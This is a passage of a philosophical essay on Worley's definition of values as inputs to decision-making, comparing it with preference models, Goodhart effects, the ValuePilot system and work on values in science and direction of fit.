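# Values as inputs to decision-making: a functional definition and its difficulties

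## Background: what the definition was meant to replace

Under the input definition of values, an agent's values are the inputs to its decision process that determine its decisions, and so its actions. The decision process is whatever in the agent leads it to take one action rather than another. G Gordon Worley III (2020) proposed the definition in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* for use in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people value. Most work in the field treated values as preferences, or rankings of one option over another, and Worley wanted to replace preferences with something else.

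His own example of a preference is liking cake better than cookies. Suppose someone at a café can have a slice of cake or a cookie, and takes the cake. On a preference model, her ranking of cake above cookies explains her choice. On the input definition, what she values is whatever went into the process that led her to take the cake. "She prefers cake" then describes a pattern that an observer could find across many such choices.

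This kind of definition is functional, meaning that it identifies a thing by what it does, not by what it is made of. A clock is anything that keeps time, so a sundial and a quartz watch both qualify, though they share no parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes functionalist accounts of preference, in which a state counts as a preference because of the roles it plays, such as evaluating options and motivating action. Such accounts can extend to animals and machines because these roles do not require a human brain. The input definition likewise defines values by their role in decision-making, so it leaves open what the inputs are. Worley's best guess was valence, the positive or negative character of a feeling, but one could reject that guess and keep the definition.

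### Why structure and not content

Worley presented the idea in a session at the 2020 Foresight AGI Strategy Meeting and posted his notes on the AI Alignment Forum on 23 March 2020. The notes are a short bulleted list, and he wrote that none of it was new. They start from a loose description of values as "stuff people care about", which covers preference, taste, affinity, intention and several related words.

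Worley argued that people will probably need a mathematically exact account of the structure of human values before they can build aligned AI, but may not need an equally exact account of their content. The content is what a given person cares about, such as cake, her children's safety, or keeping her word. The structure is the form any such concern takes and how it affects what she does. A precise account of the structure would let someone model any values, including those of people nobody has studied. Most research on values concerns their content or why people hold them, so Worley set it aside as not very useful for this project.

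Worley argued that if a capable AI system did the job, someone would still have to check the result, and that people as confused about values as we are could not check it without a high risk of error.

Both steps drew objections in the comments. Rohin Shah, who summarised the agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed about the confusion but did not think that aligning AI requires resolving it. He said that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet he still regards them as more or less aligned with him. Worley replied that this works only because friends have so little power to optimise for anything, and he expected that a friend who became ten times more intelligent would make the world worse on balance. Shah did not share that intuition. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected to the point about checking. He thought people could trust an AI to find the structure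 without verifying the answer, provided they had a trustworthy process for getting there. He also doubted that anyone could write the structure down in advance, since it is as vague as the content.

Worley conceded that he did not know how much of the structure people need to understand. His working assumption was that they need to understand all of it, because he did not want to end up in a world that had neglected the problem and suffered for it. The agenda's premise is therefore more a precaution than a demonstrated requirement. The definition does not depend on that premise, since one can ask whether values are inputs to decisions without considering AI.

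### The vocabulary of preference

The models that Worley wanted to replace, and most of their terms, come from economics and decision theory. A preference ordering is a ranking of options, where $A \succcurlyeq B$ means that a person considers A at least as good as B. The ordering is complete if, for any two options, $A \succcurlyeq B$ or $B \succcurlyeq A$ (or both, which is a tie). It is transitive if $A \succcurlyeq B$ and $B \succcurlyeq C$ together imply $A \succcurlyeq C$. An ordering with both properties is called a weak ordering. In an earlier post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley described the standard model of human values as a weak ordering over all possible states of the world.

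A utility function represents the ranking with numbers, giving A a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B. By themselves, these numbers show only the order of her preferences, so 2 for cake and 1 for a cookie are equivalent to 200 and 1. Gambles make it possible to measure how strong the preferences are. Suppose she is indifferent between a cookie for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of cake and a 30% chance of nothing. If getting nothing is assigned 0 and cake is assigned 1, the cookie is assigned 0.7. Frank Ramsey pioneered this way of measuring in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944.

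Revealed preferences are the rankings that an observer derives from a person's choices. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she ranks cake at least as high as a cookie if she ever chose cake when a cookie was also available. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Stated preferences are the rankings a person reports when asked. They can differ from the revealed ones. For example, she may say she prefers fruit but take cake every time.

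AI researchers add two notions. A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet, so hers covers cafés that she will never enter. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action, for how good that action is in that state by the agent's lights. In the standard form that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, the utility of a whole course of events $\xi$ is the sum of the rewards along the way:

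$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Such a sum cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless each state includes everything relevant about the past, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. The main techniques for teaching AI systems what people want still rely on something like this sum. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback infers one from people's comparisons between a system's outputs.

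Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common this way of thinking is. They annotated 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. However, they drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training AI systems on human feedback, so it was bound to include many papers that rely on preferences. Annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, compared with about 85% on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles. Even after allowing generously for these limitations, preferences were the usual stand-in for values in this literature.

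### What Worley held against preference models

Worley regarded preference theory as the best attempt so far. He listed his objections to it in a few terse bullet points, including one about Goodhart effects that he had forgotten and added later.

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure hard makes it diverge from its target. Worley treats a preference in a formal model as a measure, not as the thing people care about. For example, a dessert service that wants to raise the number of times a customer picks cake could bake better cake, but it could also hide the cookies. The more options the service can search through, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one scores well because of the gap between the count and what the customer wants. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes the general claim that a powerful agent optimising a proxy U for true values V will implicitly seek out the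 places where U exceeds V.

Worley called these effects robust. Shah complained that he had asserted this without arguing for it, and Worley replied that he had made the case elsewhere. Later mathematical work supports a more conditional claim. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Where very large discrepancies are not too rare, optimising the measure can damage the goal. It is hard to know which case applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can in practice translate human preferences perfectly into a formal objective, and that without a mathematical description of the resulting gap, one cannot distinguish it from gaps that lead to failure under strong optimisation.

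Worley proposed modelling the processes that generate preferences, to make the gap between measure and target much smaller. Shah doubted that the processes that generate something are easier to model than the thing itself (he finds humans much easier to model than evolution), and Worley agreed that they are harder. The proposal also doesn't fully escape the complaint, because any reading of someone's decision inputs would itself be a measure that a powerful system could optimise.

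An observer who infers preferences from behaviour also learns nothing about choices that never came up. Worley called the preferences this hides latent. Someone who has never tasted a persimmon may be disposed to pick it over cake every time, but no record of her past choices will show this. Asking helps in some cases. People can say which lottery prize they would like to win, for example, though they never get to choose one. But they cannot report a liking they have yet to discover. Worley suggested in the comments that such preferences are latent only because data is missing, and that an observer could find them in advance by looking earlier in the process that generates them. This is a reason to study the inputs to decisions instead of the decisions themselves, if anyone can observe those inputs.

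Even an observed choice fits more than one ranking. Someone who takes cake over cookies may like cake better, or she may like cookies better and have chosen badly, out of habit or because she misread a label. To rule out the second explanation, the observer has to assume something about how well people's choices serve their ends. This is a normative assumption about what counts as rational or valuable, and the observer cannot get it from watching her. Without such assumptions, Worley wrote, there are too many free variables. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that ranks apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence, though the latter is useless for predicting what she will buy next. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result of this kind in 2018.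 An observer who has only behaviour to go on faces the same problem when inferring an input instead of a ranking, so the complaint counts more against a method of finding values than against a definition of them.

Worley's remaining worry was about how much of the circumstances a preference should include. "I like cake better than cookies" is a general claim, and general claims can add up to an inconsistent set. Suppose she takes cake over a cookie after dinner, a cookie over fruit with her coffee, and fruit over cake after a run. Strip out the circumstances and she prefers cake to cookies, cookies to fruit and fruit to cake, which violates transitivity. The best-known argument that this is irrational is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. A dealer trades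 her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and she is thirty cents poorer with the stamp she started with. (The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever has gone before.)

The alternative is to include the circumstances in her preferences, so that she prefers cake to cookies at this precise moment. This removes the cycle, because cake after dinner and cake after a run are now different options. But it also makes her preferences much less useful to know, since tomorrow she will choose between options she has never ranked. Worley referred readers to Stuart Armstrong's attempt at a repair, which takes roughly this approach. According to *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Armstrong ties every state of the world to its causal history and treats preferences as partial, covering only the states that a person has in mind. Worley thought that this solved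 most of the problems with orderings. But it gives a person's values at one moment rather than values that persist, and it requires a solution to the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a head come to refer to things outside it.

Worley concluded that preference models try to specify values at the wrong level of abstraction. Four years later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argued that a preference only ranks two options and omits why someone favours one of them. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a model that omits these can't easily extend someone's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still assume that a person works out the ranking from her values before she decides, whereas Worley placed the ranking after the decision.

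## The definition step by step: acting, deciding, process and input

Worley puts preferences after decisions, so something else has to come before decisions. The agenda assumes that an agent acts, that its actions result from decisions, that a process generates those decisions, and that values are inputs to that process. Each assumption depends on the one before it.

### From causing events to deciding

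Worley wrote that agents have "fuzzy but definable boundaries". Everything in one moment causes everything in the next, up to the limit of the speed of light, so there is no sharp physical line around a person. But the parts of some clusters of matter interact in a coordinated enough way that it makes sense to model those clusters as agents, separate from everything else. The woman in the café is one such cluster. Her glasses could be counted as part of it or not, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which.

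Worley says an agent acts when it causes events. A woman who lifts a cake off the counter is acting. This definition is too broad, because her body also warms her chair and throws a shadow on the table. In the comments, Charlie Steiner made a more general objection. He argued that to call something an action, we need some notion that the agent could have done something else, and that this notion belongs to our descriptions of agents, not to physics. He thought the decision process also belongs to our descriptions, since we can find one only by first describing the world in terms that posit it. Worley agreed. He called the model a first pass with a lot of hand-waving, and said that the world contains only "a soup of stuff interacting with other stuff".

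The next assumption is that deciding is the process that leads to one action rather than another possible action. She took the cake but could have taken the cookie, whereas nothing in her selects one shadow over another. The cookie was a possible choice if she would have taken it had something relevant been different, for example if the cake had looked stale. If "possible" instead meant possible given the exact state of the world at that moment, nobody in a deterministic world would ever decide anything.

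The agenda then says that a "decision generation process" makes the decisions. Read literally, this describes two processes, deciding and generating decisions, but the second adds nothing to the first. In an earlier post, Worley had used "decision" for the process itself. It is simpler to speak of one decision process and keep "decision" for its outcome, the action she takes.

The last step defines values as the inputs that determine what the process decides. The agent's boundary separates the woman from the café, and her liking for cake lies inside it. But to be an input, that liking must lie outside the decision process, so there must be a second boundary within her, between the process and its inputs. Worley gives a rough way to find the agent's boundary, which is to look for matter that interacts with itself. He gives no way to find the second boundary, and most of the definition's difficulties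 start with that omission.

### What it takes to determine a decision

The agenda has no equations, but its last step is easy to write as one:

$$d = G(v, b, o, s)$$

Here $d$ is the decision and $G$ is the decision process. The inputs are her values $v$, her beliefs $b$, the options $o$, and the state $s$ that she and her surroundings are in, such as how hungry she is and who is with her.

"Determine" could mean that $v$ settles the decision by itself. That is too strong, since the same love of cake leads to different orders depending on what the café has left. A more reasonable reading is that changing $v$ while holding everything else fixed changes the decision. In symbols, there is some other set of values $v'$ for which

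$$G(v', b, o, s) \neq G(v, b, o, s)$$

in at least some circumstances. The inequality can't hold in all of them. If the café has only fruit, her attitude to cake makes no difference. And if she has two sufficient reasons to take the cake, because she likes it and because her aunt baked it, then removing either reason alone leaves her decision as it was. The liking still counts as an input, since it would have made a difference on a day when the aunt had baked nothing.

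This is a claim about interventions, so observing a correlation isn't enough to establish it. Suppose people who say they love cake also buy more of it. Both the talk and the purchases might come from having grown up above a bakery, in which case changing how much they love cake wouldn't change how much they buy.

In this sense, "determine" has a clear meaning that one could test, at least in a system that an experimenter can adjust. But the test doesn't single out values, because beliefs and options pass it as easily. If we tell the woman that the cake contains nuts, to which she is allergic, she will take the cookie. If we remove the cake from the counter, she will take something else. Steiner noticed this too, and inserted "(all inputs?)" where the agenda refers to the inputs to the process. The equation separates $v$ from the other inputs only by giving it its own letter, so it doesn't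 settle which inputs count as $v$.

### Three uses of the word "values"

Worley did not always put values at this point in the chain. His posts use the word "values" in three ways, and the differences affect what he can claim.

*Values, Valence, and Alignment* uses "value" and "preference" interchangeably for anything that answers questions of the form "what should one do?". The post describes a brain made up of many control systems that send each other valence signals, and a person's values are her experience of the brain adding those signals up. On this reading, values come after the signals and result from combining them. An agent without valence therefore has no values, however sensibly it chooses, whereas the input definition leaves open whether it has any. Because the post equates values with preferences, it also follows that if preferences come after decisions, as Worley later held,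 values do too.

In another post from before the agenda, Worley presented what he called a new model. A process generates decisions, preferences are probability distributions over those decisions, and "values", like "aesthetics" and "axiology", is an abstraction for talking about such distributions. In this model, her valuing cake can't explain why she took it, any more than a batting average makes a batter hit the ball. Worley allows an exception for people who notice their own patterns and act on them. Nor can anyone change her values directly. They would have to change the process and let the pattern follow, which is how Worley describes making someone's preferences more rational. He doesn't use "value" this way throughout the post. Near the end he treats valuing as part of the process, saying that only aligning a machine with people's decision processes, as opposed to their preferences,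 stands to capture all that humans value.

The agenda defines values as inputs to the decision process. Values are therefore causes of a decision, exist before it, and are distinct from the process that uses them. Someone who makes a single decision in her life can have values behind it, although there is no pattern to find. Worley is somewhat tentative about this definition. After listing how his model differs from preference models, he asks whether values are the inputs to the process. Steiner thought that calling the inputs "values" conflicts with the agenda's initial loose description of values. Worley answered that people name a category they roughly see in the world and then find it at several levels of abstraction. He said he had tried technical terms instead, but they confused people just as much in a different way.

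The three readings can give different answers about whether a person's values have changed. Suppose a drug dulls the woman's enjoyment of sweet things, and for a month she keeps ordering cake out of habit. If values are aggregated valence, hers changed on the first day. If they are an abstraction over patterns of decisions, they stay the same until her orders change. If they are inputs, the answer depends on whether her enjoyment was still feeding into the decision when she took the drug, since a strong enough habit might have replaced it years before. The readings can be seen as differing only over which link to call "values" in a single chain that runs from signals to a total, to a decision and to a pattern. The choice of link still matters to a friend who orders for her during that month and wants to respect what she values.

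### A system with a separate input for values

The agenda's definition is literally true of some software. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) built a system that ranks the actions open to someone in an everyday situation, mostly at home. One of its two parts is a neural network that reads a description of the situation and of each action, and scores them on six value dimensions: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A score of 1 means that an action strongly supports that value, −1 means that it strongly contradicts the value, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Luo and colleagues trained the network on scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and scored and people then reviewed.

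The second part is the action-selection module, a fixed set of formulas. It takes the network's scores and, as a separate argument, six numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how much a particular person cares about each dimension. Those six numbers are $v$, the formulas are $G$, and the scores and the list of actions stand in for beliefs, options and state. Anyone can change $v$ without changing the scores, the list of actions or the formulas.

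One of the situations that Luo and colleagues put to people works well as an example. On a hot day a student has just poured the last of the orange juice and notices her flatmate looking at her. She could drink it all, or she could fetch another cup and pour half for him. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only energy (which includes food and drink) and fairness matter, and that the network returns these scores:

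| | Energy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drink it all | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Share it | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Now take two students. The first gives energy a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.3, and the second does the reverse. The module begins by pushing each weight $p$ towards the extremes:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(p-0.5)}}$$

This turns 0.8 into 0.95 and 0.3 into 0.12. It then adjusts the network's scores to the person. For each score $\rho$ it computes how closely the size of the score matches her sharpened weight, and mixes the two in fixed proportions:

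$$r = 0.3\,\bigl(1-\bigl||\rho|-p'\bigr|\bigr) + 0.7\,\rho$$

For the first student, drinking all the juice gets an adjusted score of 0.81 on energy and −0.26 on fairness, and sharing gets 0.41 and 0.66. The module adjusts the situation's scores in the same way. It then multiplies each action's score on a dimension by $1/(1+e^{-|r^s|})$, where $r^s$ is the situation's adjusted score on that dimension, so that a dimension counts for more in situations where it is at stake. Here the factor is about 0.65 for both dimensions.

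Finally, the module compares the actions in pairs. On each dimension, it passes the difference between the two scaled scores through another S-shaped curve, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far one action beats the other. It multiplies these numbers by the sharpened weights and adds them up. For the first student, the total is 0.58 for drinking over sharing and 0.49 for sharing over drinking. An action's net score is its own total minus the other action's, divided by the number of actions, so drinking gets +0.04 and sharing gets −0.04, and she drinks the juice. For the second student, the totals are 0.38 for drinking and 0.69 for sharing, so drinking gets −0.15 and she shares.

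The two students face the same situation, options and scores, and differ only in $v$. This is the sense of "determine" given above. The example also shows that a decision can stay the same when an input that determines it changes. If the first student's energy weight stays at 0.8 and her fairness weight rises from 0.3, she still doesn't share at 0.4 or 0.46, but she does at 0.47. Her concern for fairness can therefore rise by half without changing what she does.

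Luo and colleagues also compared the system's rankings with people's. Forty participants rated the importance of the six dimensions and then ranked the actions in 11 situations, but Luo and colleagues kept the data of only ten after screening the questionnaires. The module's top action matched the person's first choice 46% of the time, against 32% for a version without the personal weights and 35% for GPT-4o mini, the best of the language models given the same weights. This is weak evidence that such weights drive people's choices. The sample is small, and participants were instructed to rank the actions according to the weights they had just given, which builds in some of the match. The version "without" weights may also have been partly influenced by them, because the reported change removes the weights from the final sum, but the earlier adjustment uses them too. These problems matter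 little for the definition, because ValuePilot's designers made values a separate input to its decisions, whether or not people decide this way.

### Moving an input into the process

The trouble is that the slot is optional. A programmer could write the first student's weights, 0.8 and 0.3, directly into the formulas and delete the argument. The new module would rank the actions exactly as the old one does for her, in every situation, but it would have no input for values. The same works for any function. If $x$ stands for beliefs, options and state together, then

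$$G(v, x) = G_v(x)$$

where $G_v$ is a process with the values built in. Nothing in the decisions themselves can show which of the two is right, and so a claim that values are inputs has to rest on something besides what the agent decides.

Conversely, part of the process can become an input. The adjustment step mixes a personal component with the network's score in proportions of 0.3 to 0.7, and Luo and colleagues chose 0.3 because it fitted human decisions best. For a student with a weight of 0.8 on energy and 0.45 on fairness, the module has her drink the juice when this constant is 0.3 and share it in the same situation when the constant is 0. The constant therefore passes the test for determining decisions, as her fairness weight does. If the programmers let each user choose the constant, it would become a seventh number in the list and perhaps, by the input definition, a value, even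 though the module would work as before for anyone who left it at 0.3.

The problem is easier to see with a simpler device, such as a thermostat. One thermostat has a dial set to 20 degrees and turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than that. Another has no dial and is wired to do the same at 20 degrees. They behave identically unless someone turns the dial, but only the first has the target temperature as a separate input. If values are inputs, then the first thermostat values 20 degrees (in whatever thin sense a thermostat values anything) and the second values nothing, even though it also keeps rooms at 20. Most people willing to say that a thermostat values a temperature would say it of both.

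The two thermostats don't really behave alike, since turning the dial changes what the first one does, and an intervention would bring out this difference. But this treats the dial as part of the surroundings that the thermostat responds to, which makes it look more like $s$ than $v$. It is also unclear whose value the setting is, though the person who turned the dial to 20 seems a better candidate than the thermostat.

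The same problem arises with people. Take two witnesses who always tell the truth in court. The first is tempted by a convenient lie, weighs it against honesty, and tells the truth. The second never thinks of lying, so it is not among the options she considers. Honesty is an input to the first witness's decision, but for the second it is built into the process, or into whatever part of the process generates options. (Worley mentioned that the process must somehow generate its own set of choices, but set the matter aside.) The second witness clearly doesn't value honesty less. If anything, people tend to say of someone like her that honesty is part of who she is.

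### Whether independent alteration settles it

A natural reply is that something is an input if one could change it without changing the rest of the agent. The dial meets this test, and so do ValuePilot's weights, since serving a new user doesn't require retraining the network. On this view, whether something is an input or part of the process depends on how the agent is built, not on the equation used to describe it.

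In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls values descriptive when they describe the directions in which an agent tries, within its limits, to push the world. Such a description may be the simplest account of what the agent does, and it's enough for someone who only wants to help, because they can push the same way. But it may leave open why the agent has these values and not others, when it would stop having them (perhaps because it rewrote itself), and how someone could change them in a chosen direction or change the agent's development so that it ended up with different ones. Values are specifiable to the extent that these questions have answers.

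Both thermostats have the same descriptive value, but one has a dial, which makes its value specifiable. The input definition looks like an attempt to give people specifiable values. If it works, knowing someone's values also means knowing what you would have to change for her to decide differently.

Benson-Tilsen's clearest example is the textbook agent with a utility function in a box. The agent searches for the action it predicts will lead to the highest-scoring world, and rewriting the function is enough to redirect it. He does not think people are like this. Humans have many built-in determinants of behaviour, but these do not fully make up what we call our values, and there may be no component in a person that is "the values". He has doubts even about the box, because the agent must already understand which worlds are possible to define a utility function over them, and acquiring that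 understanding may have changed what it values. Suppose the woman in the café learns how the hens that laid the eggs in the cake live. She now believes something new about the cake, and she may also come to care about hens. To change $b$ while holding $v$ fixed, or the reverse, someone would have to prevent learning from affecting both, as it ordinarily does in people.

The reply also has a problem with machines. A technician with a soldering iron can change the second thermostat's target and nothing else. If the test is how easily someone can make the change, then whether the thermostat values 20 degrees depends on who is available and what tools they have. If the test is whether anybody could do it in principle, then almost any constant qualifies, including ValuePilot's 0.3, and the distinction between input and process disappears again. Perhaps there is a sensible standard in between,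 such as whether the agent or its makers have a regular means of making the change. But the agenda doesn't contain one, and it would take some argument to show that what a person values depends on such a standard.

One of Worley's own remarks makes his definition harder to defend. In the post with the new model, he said that the decision process is "inseparable from its implementation up to the limit of functional equivalence". He meant that nobody can simplify the algorithm and get the same result in every case unless the simpler version is functionally equivalent to the original. But the thermostats are functionally equivalent as long as the dial isn't moved, and so are $G(v, x)$ with $v$ held constant and $G_v(x)$. By this standard, the two versions in each pair don't differ, so there is no fact about whether the target is an input.

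According to the rest of the remark, each decision depends on the agent's causal history, which includes the whole past of the universe. The test for "determine" is to change what the woman values and hold everything else fixed. If everything else includes the past that gave her those values, we have to imagine someone with exactly her history who cares about something different. This is coherent, since experimenters routinely make changes from outside, and a drug can alter someone's tastes without altering her childhood. The remark can also be read more modestly, as a claim that there are no shortcuts to predicting a decision exactly. That claim would be true of ValuePilot, even though it has a separate slot for values. So the remark doesn't refute the input definition, but it does mean that Worley can't treat the process as self-contained, with a boundary that shows where the inputs begin.

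Philosophers of science face a practical version of the same question. Scientists who advise the public have to make choices that depend on values, and their values may differ from the public's. Many proposals for dealing with this assume that values can be separated from everything else, so that a scientist could disclose hers or the public could supply its own. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, calls this packaging values for transfer, and compares it to handing someone an envelope with a list inside. ValuePilot's six numbers are such a list, but Winsberg argues that nobody can write one for scientific decisions.

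He starts with a pedestrian who sees a truck coming and asks an expert whether she can cross before it arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and also weigh her being hit against her getting across. She might tell the expert to err on the side of safety, but that is little use unless she says by how much. If the expert has to pick between two brands of speed detector, one of which gives higher readings, her instruction settles the choice only if she puts safety above everything else, and hardly anyone does. So to guide a decision, values have to include how much someone cares about one thing relative to another, not just what she cares about.

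Real research involves many more such comparisons. Winsberg's example is a model, published by Gibbs and colleagues in 2021, that estimates the effects of a minimum price for alcohol in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. Had they used ten, the model could have shown money moving from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. A modeller who thinks that outcome terrible has a reason to use ten groups, while one who thinks the lives saved matter far more has a reason to use five, so that the finding doesn't distract from the policy's benefits. How much either of them minds may also depend on whether it happens in 2024 or in 2054, when they might expect the poorest to be better off. A model involves dozens of such choices, and the people making them may not be aware of what part their values play. Winsberg concludes that values and credences (degrees of belief)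 are entangled, so neither the person deciding nor an observer can fully separate them in a decision.

An observer would also need to know the rule by which the person combines the two. Winsberg's examples are maximising expected utility, being averse to risk, and guarding against the worst outcome. The rule belongs to $G$ in the equation, but here too the same trait can be assigned to more than one part. Suppose someone would rather have £40 for certain than a coin flip for £100. Maybe each extra pound is worth less to her than the last. If the worth of a sum is its square root, then £40 is worth 6.3, and the flip is worth half of 10, which is 5. Or maybe every pound is worth the same to her, but her decision process treats a one-in-two chance of winning as if it were one in four, so that the flip is worth only £25. Her caution is a value on the first account and part of the process on the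 second. An observer could distinguish these two accounts from her choices over a long enough series of gambles, but could not distinguish $G(v, x)$ from $G_v(x)$ that way, however long the series.

Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Winsberg holds that values and beliefs are conceptually distinct but nearly impossible to separate in practice. He would therefore accept giving them separate letters, $v$ and $b$. But his argument is a problem for the idea that values are whatever one can alter independently. If nobody can isolate what the alcohol modellers value, then in practice nobody can replace it and leave the rest of their judgement unchanged. The criterion would then imply that the modellers have no values, whereas Winsberg argues that values influence everything they do.

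This argument has a gap, because failing to communicate something doesn't show that it isn't separate. A thermostat's dial could be behind a sealed panel and still be separate from the rest of the mechanism. Values can also be partly communicated. Winsberg grants that if an adviser could disclose values wildly different from yours, you would at least learn to disregard the advice, so a rough idea of the adviser's values would be better than none. His argument also concerns decisions with an enormous number of consequences, so it may not apply well to simple choices, such as one about cake.

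A defender of the input definition can't adopt Winsberg's own view of values, though. For him, values are what a theorist has to posit to make sense of someone's decisions as rational, whether or not anything in that person's head corresponds to them. The agenda was meant to identify the causes of decisions, and values of this kind don't cause them.

Worley's reply to Steiner suggests one solution. If the world is a soup and all these distinctions belong to our models, then the line between process and input is wherever a modeller finds it useful. But then one modeller could list honesty among the second witness's values and another could build it into her decision process, even if they agreed about everything she will ever do and everything that happens in her brain. To say that one of them is wrong, Worley would have to find something that feeds into decisions from its own place in the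 brain. He seems to have anticipated this, since the agenda describes what remains as a neuroscience problem.

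## Which inputs count as values

Steiner's question "(all inputs?)" needs an answer even if we set aside the problem that any input can be rewritten as part of the process. If everything that determines what the woman in the café orders is one of her values, then "the cake contains nuts" is one of them, but nobody uses the word that way. This definition would also defeat Worley's purpose, because an AI system trying to act on her values would have to count her tiredness among them.

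So the definition needs a further condition to determine which inputs count as values. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several that could work, mostly while studying other problems.

### Four test cases

A driver believes that the bridge on her usual route is closed, so she takes the longer road. If she believed it was open, she would cross it. Her belief determines her decision, but it isn't one of her values.

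Irrelevant numbers can also determine decisions. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 students on an MBA course six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real sale, and the rules made it in students' interest to state their true maximum. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. For every product, students with digits above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than those below it. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their digits.

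The numbers may exaggerate the effect, since each fifth contained only about eleven students. When experimenters later asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for a random price, that price had no effect on their valuations. *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication and re-evaluates the size of such effects. But the example only requires that the digits sometimes change someone's bid. When they do, they pass the test for determining a decision, because different digits would have led to a different bid, yet nobody would say that the student values her digits.

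A man who is trying to give up smoking hates wanting cigarettes and would take a pill to get rid of the desire. One night he buys a packet anyway. His craving determines what he does, but a friend who wanted to respect his values wouldn't offer him a cigarette.

The definition includes too much in these three cases and too little in the last. An accountant sincerely believes that she ought to give a tenth of her income to people in extreme poverty. She defends this view at dinner and feels bad when a charity writes to her, but she has never given anything, and no change in her circumstances would lead her to give. Most people would say that she values helping the poor and fails to live up to it. But her conviction isn't an input to any decision about her money, so the definition leaves it out. A filter can't fix this, because it can only remove inputs from the list.

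A defender could reply that the conviction is on the list because it affects what she says at dinner. But a colleague's wish to look generous could lead him to make the same speech, so these effects on decisions don't show that she cares about the poor and he doesn't.

An economist who defines preference by choice would dispute two of these verdicts, saying that the accountant doesn't value giving and that the smoker does value smoking, at least at eleven at night. But this would bring back the revealed preferences that Worley wanted to replace. He started from "stuff people care about", which seems to include the accountant's conviction and exclude the smoker's craving. A good filter should therefore exclude the bridge, the digits and the craving, and the resulting definition should include the conviction.

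### Keeping every cause

One could also count every input as a value. Philosophers of science face a similar problem, because they use "values" for many of the things besides evidence that influence scientists. Elliott and Korf (2024), in *Values in Science*, distinguish four concepts in that literature: criteria for choosing, causal factors, beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable, and desirable things themselves. The causal concept is the closest to the input definition. Helen Zhao, whose work they discuss, calls values of this kind decision vectors, "factors that play some causal role in scientific decision-making". A scientist may pursue a theory because it predicts well or because it will protect her job, and both reasons count as values in this sense.

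For some purposes this is the right list. Someone who wants to know everything that sways a field should include financial interests that the scientists don't notice. Elliott and Korf see the breadth as a strength in such work. But they also report Justin Biddle's complaint that only some of the factors filling the gap between evidence and decision are really values. They note, too, that the causal concept could make it harder to see the difference between a value and a bias.

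They suggest in passing that one could count only psychological causes, but not every psychological cause is a value. This restriction would exclude the roadblock at the bridge but still include the driver's belief that it is there, the craving, and the effect of the digits once a student has read them.

### Direction of fit

The most natural way to exclude the driver's belief is to point out that it concerns how things are, not how she wants them to be. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in what he bought, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the shopping list because the person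 who has them tries to make the world fit them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and the filter would keep only inputs that work like the shopping list.

Michael Smith put the difference between belief and desire in causal terms in 1987. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes her to make it so. If the driver sees cars crossing the bridge, she stops believing that it is closed, but noticing that she isn't home yet doesn't stop her wanting to be home.

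In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief by their effects on action. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other state, but both concern only what the states do, which suits Worley's approach because it keeps the definition functional.

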